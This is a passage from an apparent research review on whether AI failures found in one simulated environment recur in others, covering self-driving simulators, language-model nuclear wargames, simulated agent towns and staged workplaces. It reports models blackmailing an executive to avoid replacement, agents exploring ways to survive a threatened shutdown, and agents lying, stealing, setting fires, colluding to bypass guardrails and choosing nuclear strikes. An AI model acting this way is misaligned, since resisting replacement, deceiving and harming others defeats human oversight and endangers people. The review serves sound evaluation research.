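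Estimates of how often a test's verdict changes between runs vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

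Flakiness can look like a disagreement between simulators. Suppose a scenario fails with probability $q_1$ in one simulator and $q_2$ in another. A single run in each gives different verdicts with probability $q_1(1-q_2)+q_2(1-q_1)$. Two runs in the same simulator differ with probability $2q_1(1-q_1)$ in the first and $2q_2(1-q_2)$ in the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between simulators leaves

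$$(q_1-q_2)^2.$$

If the scenario fails half the time in both simulators, single runs from the two disagree 50% of the time even though the failure rates are equal. Two runs in the same simulator also disagree 50% of the time, so the formula correctly gives zero. If the scenario fails 90% of the time in one simulator and 10% in the other, runs disagree 82% of the time between simulators and 18% within each, which leaves a real difference of 64 percentage points. Testers need at least two runs of each scenario in each simulator to make this calculation.

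Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, because about a fifth of the simulator's messages never reached PeVi. Random variation in Pro-SiVIC is therefore unlikely to explain most of the violations that failed to recur there. Repeating runs can take a long time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each, so running 400 such scenarios ten times would take one machine 36 days.

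### Searching for failures that simulators share

One remedy is to report a failure only when it occurs in more than one simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues tried this in *Two is Better Than One* (2023) with three neural networks that steer a car within its lane. They combined results from two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a third, which models a small electric car called Donkey Car. A list of points defined each road, and every simulator drew the same smooth curve through them. A run failed if the car left its lane.

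Researchers generated roads separately in the BeamNG and Udacity simulators, then ran each set in the other simulator as well. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, calculated the share of roads in each group that caused a failure in each simulator, and multiplied the two shares to get a combined score. One group of roads with three turns always caused failures in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so it scored zero. That score was correct, since none of those roads caused a failure in the Donkey Car simulator.

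They tested each network on ordinary simulator images and on images altered to look real, which made six cases. In four of them, the combined score, which is the product of the two simulators' scores, correlated better with failure rates in the third simulator than either score did alone. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. Multiplying the scores may help identify dangerous roads, but it distorts the failure rates. If a network fails 10% of the time on a group of roads in every simulator, the combined score for that group is 1%.

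Biagiola and colleagues checked for agreement only after each search had finished, so a search could spend hours refining a failure peculiar to one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, made agreement part of the search itself. Their method, MultiSim, works as follows:

1. Generate random roads and run the driving system on each one in two simulators.
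2. Record how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in each simulator, how much those two distances differ, and how unlike earlier roads this one is.
3. Favour roads with large deviations, close agreement and unfamiliar shapes, and replace some of the others with new random roads.
4. Combine and alter the favoured roads to make new ones, and repeat until the time runs out.
5. Keep the roads on which the car left its lane in both simulators.
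6. Run a sample of these five times each in a third simulator, and count a failure as valid only if it occurs every time.

The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems using every pair of the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's sampled failures were valid, compared with 65% for the earlier method of Biagiola and colleagues and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The single-simulator searches faced a stricter test, because their failures had to recur in both of the other simulators, while MultiSim's had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. The comparison with the earlier method is fairer, and it shows a small gain.

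The best pair of simulators also depended on the system being tested. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, 99% and 98% of failures were valid for two systems, but only about 25% were valid for the third. For that system, BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. A higher share of valid failures did not always mean a higher number of them. For one system, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many valid failures as the best pair did.

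### The failures that agreement discards

Requiring agreement between simulators also removes real failures that only one simulator can represent. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *SimFusion* of how many failures this might remove. They ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simpler, faster one. They tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian or respond to a car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. Failures included coming too close to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

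Autoware Mini had the same pass-or-fail result in both simulators in 78.5% of scenarios, and FrenetiX did in 62.3%, but nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Scenarios that failed in one simulator also failed in the other 6.5% to 25.4% of the time, depending on the driving system and on which simulator's failures were checked in the other.

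Two simulators can agree on most scenarios simply because most scenarios pass. If each shows failures in 10% of scenarios and their results are unrelated, they will still agree 82% of the time. The share of one simulator's failures that recur in the other is much more informative.

The simpler simulator gives Autoware Mini the exact position of every obstacle, so it can't reproduce failures in which the software misreads its laser sensor data. In the scenario with a car cutting in, searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures per run. Searches of the same length in the simpler one found none that recurred in the detailed simulator. Counting only failures that occur in both simulators would probably have discarded most of the 129.

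The SimFusion method uses a classifier to predict, from a scenario's description, whether the two simulators will give the same result. If the classifier predicts that they will, the scenario runs only in the simpler simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. This produced 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The method still missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for Autoware Mini's pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX.

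An extended version of MultiSim also predicts where the simulators will disagree, but it discards those scenarios. They tend to lie between roads the system handles and roads on which it fails, so this version may miss the point at which a system starts to become dangerous. SimFusion avoids this problem by treating the detailed simulator as the more accurate one, which is reasonable for laser sensors but harder to justify when the two simulators are of similar quality.

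MultiSim's final check also tends to reject rare failures, because a road must cause a failure five times in a row. A road that causes a failure in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of doing this, and one that causes a failure in 1% of runs has almost no chance. The check suits failures like those of the invented Model X, which always fails on a few particular inputs. It would reject almost every failure of Model Y, which fails occasionally on any input, even if Y were equally dangerous in all three simulators.

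### What language-model tests lack

These studies are an easier test of carry-over than the power grid and the chemical plant. Different teams built the simulators, but the researchers used the same scenarios and definition of failure in each. In the lane-keeping studies, they also trained the driving networks on images from all the simulators.

Keeping only the failures that occur in both simulators makes sense for driving because the simulators approximate the same physics. If a car reliably stays in its lane in one simulator and leaves it on the same road in another, at least one simulator is inaccurate, and a test track could show which. A simulated company and a simulated town represent different situations, so a language model might sabotage the company and behave well in the town, and both results could be correct. Discarding the sabotage because it occurred in only one environment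 would lose a true finding about when the model is dangerous.

Other lessons don't depend on physics. Anyone comparing two environments can repeat runs in each before attributing a difference in results to the environments. They can also take the failures found in each environment and test them in the other, since Borg and colleagues would have reported either 34% or 90% if they had worked in only one direction.

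Five numbers or a list of points can recreate a driving scenario almost exactly, but tests of language-model agents usually have no shared format for recreating one team's sabotage scenario in another team's simulation. Researchers have to compare totals or broad types of failure instead. Borg and colleagues' totals were close, at 57% and 59%, and without matched scenarios they could not have discovered that two-thirds of the violations found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC.

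## Did separate wargames find the same nuclear escalation?

Several teams have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises, or asked them for advice, and recorded how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. These studies come close to a test of carry-over because the teams built different simulations and looked for the same catastrophe, although nobody planned them as such a test.

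Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two wargames as giving similar results. Both produced the same kind of failure, but at very different rates. In the earlier one, nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of any model's actions, except for one model without safety training. In the later one, most models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of runs.

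### Where nuclear strikes were rare

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated 14 days in a world of eight invented nations. In each run, one model played all eight. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The prompts said that actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Each of five models, all now long out of date, completed ten runs from each of three starting points: no prior event, an invasion and a cyberattack.

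GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes in 30 runs each, though a model that launches them in about 10% of runs could plausibly launch none in 30. GPT-3.5 launched 29 strikes in 30 runs and Llama-2-Chat launched 11. Strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of each of these two models' actions. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions or behave safely, launched about 20 strikes per run, or 7% of its actions.

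How rare the strikes were depends on whether one counts actions or runs. GPT-3.5 took several hundred actions per run, so a strike in 0.2% of actions averages about one per run, although some runs may have had several and others none.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused this wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and only the scenario that starts without a prior event, so their study is a variant rather than a separately designed environment. With the original settings, they found 0.08 nuclear actions per nation, or about six nuclear actions per ten runs. These made up 0.25% of all actions, close to the rate for GPT-3.5.

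They then tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. This reduced the average escalation score by up to 48%. (The score weights each action by its severity, from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.) Asking the model to write privately about de-escalation before acting added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, but the score fell by 57% and nuclear actions fell to zero.

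The fall in the overall score was statistically significant, but the fall in nuclear actions is weaker evidence. If six independent strikes were equally likely to occur in either set of runs, all six would occur in the baseline set about 1.6% of the time. If the strikes came from only two runs, perhaps because one strike provoked others, that probability would be 25%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but ten runs per setting of one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion.

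Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of a running simulation. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the team filled in each with real nuclear-armed states. The model acted as an adviser and had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models each answered 5,916 crisis prompts five times, or about 29,600 responses per model.

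Depending on the model, nuclear use made up 0% to 1.9% of responses, and nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. But its many thousands of responses covered only 76 scenarios, so scenarios that reliably lead it to recommend a nuclear strike could still make up about 4% of all similar scenarios.

The answer to a crisis prompt often depended on chance. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These mixed prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek-V3.2's nuclear answers, which makes it similar to the hypothetical Model Y, which fails only occasionally on any input. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more consistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for 72% of the prompts, yet it recommended nuclear use most often.

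### Where they were common

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to expose catastrophic behaviour involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. In two war scenarios, an autonomous agent tries either to make its country a dominant power or to resist an invasion. Two laboratory scenarios involve dangerous biology. Each of the 12 models completed 100 runs of every scenario, with up to 30 rounds per run.

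In the war scenarios, the agent chose from 13 actions, one of which was catastrophic. A second language model described the results of each action and reported a bad outcome 75% of the time, to keep the agent under stress. The agent had the authority to act alone but could ask for permission, which its superior always refused. A run ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or reached the last round.

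Most models took the catastrophic action, in 13% to 99% of runs across the war and laboratory scenarios, and 71.8% of these decisions came within ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to take part in the war scenarios, so those runs don't show whether it would exercise restraint in a scenario it accepted.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice for that turn before making its own.

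The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each step a number, but the players saw only verbal descriptions. Nuclear signalling started at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and strategic nuclear threats at 850, and strategic nuclear war was 1,000. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one player reached tactical nuclear use or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. No player ever chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession.

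The 95% figure may overstate tactical nuclear use, because the steps at 850 and 950 are threats and warnings. Claude described one move at 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". A player who jumped from signalling to 850 would count as having crossed the threshold for tactical use without firing anything. The simulation also had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent accidents, and this happened in 86% of games.

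Strategic nuclear war occurred three times in 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents raised its lower choices (725 and 950) to 1,000, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. Counting only the deliberate case as a catastrophe gives 1 in 21 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 24%.

### What recurred

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Who used nuclear weapons | How often | Models, from most to least | What changed the rate |
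|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Three of five models | 0% to 0.2% of actions; 7% for GPT-4-Base | GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat; GPT-4 and Claude 2 at zero | Much higher without safety training; little difference between starting points |
| Elbaum and Panter | The one model tested | 0.25% of actions with the original settings | One model only | Zero after a prompt about de-escalation |
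| Xu and colleagues | Most of 12 models | 13% to 99% of runs, including laboratory scenarios | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest in war | Usually higher when resisting invasion than when seeking dominance |
| Payne | All three models (450 or higher) | 20 of 21 games | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | Deadlines, for GPT-5.2 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Seven of eight models | 0% to 1.9% of responses | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama 4, ERNIE, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | For threats and use combined: the country advised and, for three models, added sentences about danger |

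Of the four things that can carry over, occurrence has the best support. At least one model used nuclear weapons in every study, and the models came from several companies and generations. But the environments are not wholly independent. Three of the teams drew on the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, and all of them included nuclear use among the available actions.

In three of the studies, models also generally became more willing to choose nuclear options when the alternative was a serious loss. Xu and colleagues saw this in nearly all the models that acted in their war scenarios. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. (A game against itself counts as two appearances.) If deadlines made no difference, a split this extreme would happen about 0.3% of the time. But the games with deadlines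 also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated.

Jensen and colleagues tested pressure more cleanly by adding sentences to otherwise identical prompts. One described a threat to the state's survival, and another mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose from 12.8% to 17.0%, multiplying the odds by about 1.4. Pressure also made GPT-5.2, the only model both studies tested, escalate more in Payne's games, where the effect was far larger.

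This is suggestive, but the sentence about survival always appeared with one about a nuclear strike, so that second sentence may have caused the increase. The same addition had no significant effect on five of the eight models. In the 2024 wargame, GPT-3.5 launched fewer strikes after an invasion (7) than with no prior event (12), but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the invasion directly involved only two of the eight nations.

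The order of models is harder to compare across studies, because GPT-5.2 is the only model that any two of the separately designed studies share. Comparisons of model families are mixed. Claude models had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of nuclear use in the war scenarios of three studies, but Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the 450 threshold most often in Payne's games. If we count only deliberate strategic war, Payne's order looks more like the later benchmark's, with Gemini highest and the others at or near zero. But this depends on a single decision, which had a one-in-three chance of being Gemini's if all three models were equally likely to make it.

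Payne's ranking of the three models is itself uncertain. The published percentages correspond to 12 of 14 appearances for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 9 for GPT-5.2. If Claude and GPT-5.2 had the same true rate, a gap this large between them would occur about 38% of the time, even if every appearance were independent.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, ranking models by a common outcome can give a different order from ranking them by a rare one. When the eight models advised North Korea instead of the United States, the average rate of nuclear threats and use rose from 9.6% to 31.1%, but the models kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The correlation between their rankings by nuclear threats and by nuclear use was only about 0.40. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended threats more often than five of the other models but almost never recommended a strike.

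### Threats and strikes in the two most recent studies

The rates in the table use different units. Jensen and colleagues count single responses, while Payne counts games with many decisions in each. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, so each player made about 16 decisions per game on average. If the decisions were independent, we could roughly convert a per-response rate into a per-game rate using the earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure, with 16 decisions in place of $n$ runs.

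The next table applies that formula to the benchmark's response rates and compares the results with what happened in the games. Only GPT-5.2 appears in both the benchmark and the games. For the others, the table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Threat or use: rate per response | Predicted per game | Signalling or higher in the games | Use: rate per response | Predicted per game | 450 or higher in the games |
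|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | 93% | 93% | under 0.01% | under 0.2% | 64% |
| Gemini | 13.2% | 90% | 100% | 1.9% | 27% | 79% |
| Claude | 9.9% | 81% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 86% |

The rates for threats are compatible once we allow for the number of decisions per game. This test is easy to pass, because any rate above about 13% per decision would produce threats in at least 90% of games. Payne's signalling also includes alerts and posturing, which are milder than an explicit threat.

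The rates for nuclear use don't match at all. At the benchmark's rate, GPT-5.2 would have crossed the threshold in fewer than 1 in 600 appearances, but it did so in 9 of 14. Crossing that often would require a probability of about 6% per decision, more than 600 times the benchmark's rate. Payne's broad definition explains at most part of the difference. In four of the nine appearances, GPT-5.2's highest choice was a threat or warning at level 850 or 950, but in the other five, or 36% of all 14 appearances, it peaked at a level where players fire nuclear weapons.

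Each side in a game reacts to the other, so decisions within a game are not independent. A nuclear threat from one player changes the situation for both, and players may reach dangerous positions that few of the 76 written scenarios resemble. This could be a large part of the explanation, but neither study measures it.

### Models, menus and roles

Newer models alone can't explain the differences in rates. Nuclear use was rare in the oldest study, common in 2025 and early 2026, and rare again in the most recent benchmark. GPT-5.2 had a very high rate in one study and a very low rate in another under the same model name, so a change of generation can't explain that difference, though its settings may have differed. The 2024 wargame and the CBRN scenarios have no models in common, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the model from that of the environment.

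Differences between the action menus could explain more. Choosing actions at random gives a baseline for each study. In the war scenarios of Xu and colleagues, a player who picked one of 13 actions at random each round, for up to 30 rounds, would choose the catastrophic one in 91% of runs. A rate of 99% is therefore not far above chance, while a rate of 13% is far below it. At least six of Payne's 30 steps are at 450 or higher, so a random player would reach that threshold in about 97% of games of average length. In the benchmark, a random adviser would recommend nuclear use 20% of the time, and no model came close to that rate.

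A short list of options can also leave out what a model would otherwise suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" for a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis responses. Models proposed 40 alternatives across all the policy areas tested, and only one included a nuclear element. But the sample is small, and most alternatives resembled an existing option with conditions attached.

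The environments also differ in how much pressure they put on the models. Xu and colleagues deliberately made it impossible for the agent to complete its task fully while remaining harmless and honest. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them with a reputation for unpredictability, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The benchmark has no opponent and no mounting losses, so a model loses nothing by recommending caution. These differences in pressure could produce much higher rates of nuclear use in the two longer simulations even if the models' tendencies were identical.

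The role assigned to the model may also matter. The model played a military and foreign-policy decision-maker in the 2024 wargame, an autonomous agent under a superior in the CBRN scenarios, a head of state in Payne's games and an adviser in the benchmark. No team tested the same model in several of these roles while keeping the crisis the same. The closest evidence comes from changing the country the model advises. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 12.6% of responses when advising the United States and 55.0% when advising North Korea, about eight times the odds. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Since changing the country can have this much effect, changing the role from adviser to head of state could too.

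These explanations are all plausible, but the studies can't show how much each contributes, because any two of the studies differ in several ways. A matched comparison would run the same model versions through at least two of the simulations. Three of the teams have released much of what this would require: the code for the 2024 wargame, the code for Payne's games, and the benchmark's scenarios and prompts.

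It would also need one definition of the catastrophe, such as the first nuclear weapon that a model deliberately fires, with threats and accidents counted separately. Reporting that event both per decision and per game would remove the confusion over units. Researchers could then change one feature at a time, for example by making the benchmark's adviser the head of state, or by posing a tense position from the middle of one of Payne's games as a single question. If GPT-5.2 recommended restraint in that single question too, the role or the history of play would be a more likely cause of the escalation than the crisis itself.

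Such a comparison would need more games than Payne played. To distinguish reliably between a model that crosses the 450 threshold in 64% of its appearances and one that crosses it in 86%, researchers would need about 60 independent appearances of each instead of 14. Deliberate strategic war is much rarer, so even several hundred games might produce only a few cases.

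## Do harmful acts in one simulated workplace or society recur in another?

A single decision can end a wargame in catastrophe, but a simulated society can also fail gradually, as its agents fight, stop cooperating or run out of resources. Researchers have built several such societies, as well as simulated workplaces where a model can blackmail an executive or sabotage research.

The startup Emergence AI built a simulated town to study how agents behave over days instead of minutes. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of this town, each with ten agents and planned to run for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. All five had the same map, roles, rules and starting resources.

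Agents could talk, publish articles, vote on laws and trade the credits they needed to restore their energy. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. The instructions called violence criminal and theft illegal, but the software let agents punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per 100 actions | Confirmed deceptions |
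|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | about 1.4 | 12 |

The crimes are mainly punches, thefts and arson. The deceptions are false claims that the researchers could check against the simulation's records. The crime rate for the mixed town is estimated from the published rates of its agents.

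Which model looks most dangerous depends on which outcome counts as the catastrophe. Gemini's agents had the highest crime rate, yet all ten survived, so Gemini would rank as the least safe model if catastrophe meant crime but level with Claude if it meant extinction. Grok's agents were nearly as violent and all died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed very few crimes but also died out. Since they never cast a vote, all ten must have run out of energy.

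### One published run per town

These results come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without saying how many, and found the same overall outcome each time, although the numbers varied. If the Grok town died out in all of three runs, the true chance of extinction could plausibly be as low as 37%. With ten runs, that lower figure would be about 74%.

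Thousands of actions within a run can't substitute for more runs, because each action affects the next. On the first day in the Grok town, one agent punched another, which hit back within the same minute, and theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. The town might have developed differently after a calmer first hour. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and note that they chose cheaper models instead of each company's best.

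Press reports don't all agree on the total number of crimes. Fortune (2026) reported 683 in the Gemini town and 183 in the Grok town, while Moneywise gave 204 for Grok. For the mixed town, Alphai (2026) took a figure of 352 from a graph, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives two counts of arson by an agent called Flora, 28 in a table and 56 in the text. Some of its totals are much higher, such as 1,018 for Gemini, because they come from an automatic classifier that counted attempts, mentions of crimes and other kinds of violation.

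Total crime counts are a poor way to compare the towns, because Gemini's agents lived nearly four times as long as Grok's. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day, based on Fortune's figures.

### Claude agents among other models

The mixed town, a variant of the other towns, had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. It comes close to testing whether a model's behaviour carries over when only the agents around it change.

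Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town. In the mixed town, they committed three violations in 8,168 actions (0.04%). One agent, Kade, committed all three on the tenth day, after Flora, a Gemini agent, had set fire to Kade's home and the town library. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Three violations are too few to show that the rate rose. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. If its chance of a violation per action were the same in both towns and the violations were independent, all three would fall in the mixed town about a third of the time. Counting the quarrel as one event raises that figure to 69%. The episode is better evidence that a model with no recorded crimes among copies of itself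 can still steal, in this case from an agent that had repeatedly attacked it.

Grok's conduct changed far more. Its violation rate fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The paper suggests that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere it says the Claude pair lived among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations.

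Differences in role may also explain part of Grok's improvement. Each town had a "conflict mediator" instructed to stir up conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. A Grok agent had this role in the Grok town and took part in the first fight, while a Gemini agent had it in the mixed town. A fairer comparison would include only the three roles that Grok agents held in both towns.

It is hard to say how much the roles matter. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a thirteenfold range for a single model. However, the conflict mediator had the lowest rate, the opposite of what its instructions would suggest. The model clearly matters as well. Kade, whose role was to take risks that other agents avoided, had a rate of 3.6% in the Grok town and 0.07% with Claude in the mixed town. Several runs that rotated the models through all ten roles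 could separate the two effects.

Claude's clean record also depends on what the researchers counted. The all-Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions, 18, nearly all from agents that asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none. Akkil and colleagues excluded another 11 messages that spread false claims as part of experiments the agents had announced. The same plea sent to five agents counted as five messages, so all 29 messages came from about six episodes.

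None of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town came from its two Claude agents. Claude's rate per agent may be lower among other models, but two agents would have produced only about one episode at an unchanged rate, so seeing none is not surprising.

### A second simulation from the same company

In September 2026, Emergence AI released results from a new version of its simulation, with newer models and staged crises. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that seven identical worlds ran for 16 days while researchers introduced phishing attacks and misinformation. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations. The agents lied and stole, and in one scenario they accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might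 shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive.

The result for the town with only Grok agents closely matches the first simulation, if a Bulgarian news report is correct. *Нова притеснителна симулация* states that this town ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. Every other town lasted more than two weeks, including one of GPT-5.5 agents, so the extinction of the GPT-5-mini town did not recur with the newer GPT model.

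The repeated Grok collapse is consistent with a stable weakness in those models, but it could also come from the way the town works. One company built both simulations, and the second reused roles such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. If the town's energy rules suit Grok badly, a second town with similar rules would produce the same collapse. Testing the models in a separately designed town would help distinguish these explanations. Barkley attributes the lying and stealing to the agents in general, so it is unclear whether Claude still committed no crimes during the staged crises.

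In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) proposes that agents' own safety checks detect problems but nothing forces the agents to stop. Wang's experiments support this for agents whose plans an attacker has altered. Wang uses the collapses in Emergence World only as a "motivating analogy", so the paper does not establish what caused them.

### The Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a separate and much simpler survival simulation. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, had 30 rounds in which to earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions. Thinking also cost energy. In the standard version, the cost of a call to a model was

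$$C = k\,T\sqrt{S},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens the model generated, $S$ is its size in billions of parameters, and $k$ is 0.015. Generating 1,000 tokens therefore cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9, while a correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 depending on its difficulty. An agent that ran out of energy shut down, and could restart only if another agent donated some.

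Hansen and colleagues tested six versions of the game, each with a competitive goal (maximise your own energy) and a cooperative one (maximise the group's total). They ran each of the 12 combinations five times. In the standard competitive game, the two larger models shut down in all five runs and the three smaller models never did. When every model lost the same amount of energy per token, none of them shut down under either goal. Much of the larger models' failure therefore came from a rule of the environment, although they still used more energy than the others when the rates were equal.

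Two other changes had less predictable effects. The three smaller models still survived every competitive run when the number of available questions was halved. With a cooperative goal, some agents donated so much energy that they risked shutting down. Gemma4-E4B, one of the smaller models, used 29% of its actions to donate in the standard cooperative game and shut down in two of the five runs.

Five runs allow only rough conclusions. If a failure occurs in all five, the true failure rate could still be as low as 55%, and if none occurs, the rate could be as high as 45%. The researchers acknowledge this limit and describe their results as evidence of possible dynamics.

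In one version, an agent could also use 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across the five competitive runs. No agent did it when the goal was to maximise the group's energy.

The two simulations have no models in common, so they can't show whether a ranking of models carries over from one to the other. Agents ran out of energy in both, but both teams had built that possibility into the rules. Agents often harmed others directly in two of the Emergence World towns but rarely did so in the Energy Society.

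Different incentives could explain this contrast. A thief in Emergence World could take up to ten credits, and each agent started with three. The instructions also listed punching as a way to restore an agent's influence, alongside a warning that violence was criminal. Sabotage in the Energy Society brought no immediate gain and used up the saboteur's turn, so the saboteur could not earn energy that round. A model equally willing to harm others in both environments might therefore steal in the first but not commit sabotage in the second.

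Self-serving communication at others' expense carried over better, despite the simulations' different models and rules. In the Energy Society, agents with a competitive goal sometimes advised others to donate energy to them. They also recommended the same question to several rivals more often than cooperative agents did, even though rivals who answered it correctly would have to share the reward. In Emergence World, agents asked for credits under false pretences.

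If the harmful act is described more narrowly, as agents lying about their own resources, there is no sign that it recurred in the Energy Society. But every agent could see the others' energy levels, so such a lie would have been pointless, and its absence is no evidence that those models are more honest.

### Staged workplaces

Workplace tests usually give a single model a chance to commit one specific harmful act. They are much shorter than a 15-day simulation, so researchers can repeat them many times.

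In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave 16 models access to an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario. In an adapted version, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

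The same study included a scenario in which a model could leak confidential documents to a competitor. Models from every developer acted harmfully in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, so harmful behavior recurred across scenarios. But one team designed all the scenarios and deliberately left the models few acceptable options, so the high rates are weak evidence of how often the models would act this way in a workplace someone else designed.

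Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025, each using its own suite. Anthropic found that all the models it studied, from both companies, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. It judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, which fits o3's low blackmail rate in the email scenario. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, although Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive more often than GPT-4.1 (96% of runs against 80%). The ranking of models could therefore change with the kind of harm.

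The agreement about o3 comes from one company's tests, so it is weaker evidence than if OpenAI had found the same thing with its own scenarios. OpenAI mostly tested other behaviour, including whether models resisted attempts to bypass safeguards and whether they invented facts. The exercise showed that companies can run their tests on each other's models, but it could not establish whether separately designed suites reveal the same harmful acts, because the two suites did not cover the same acts.

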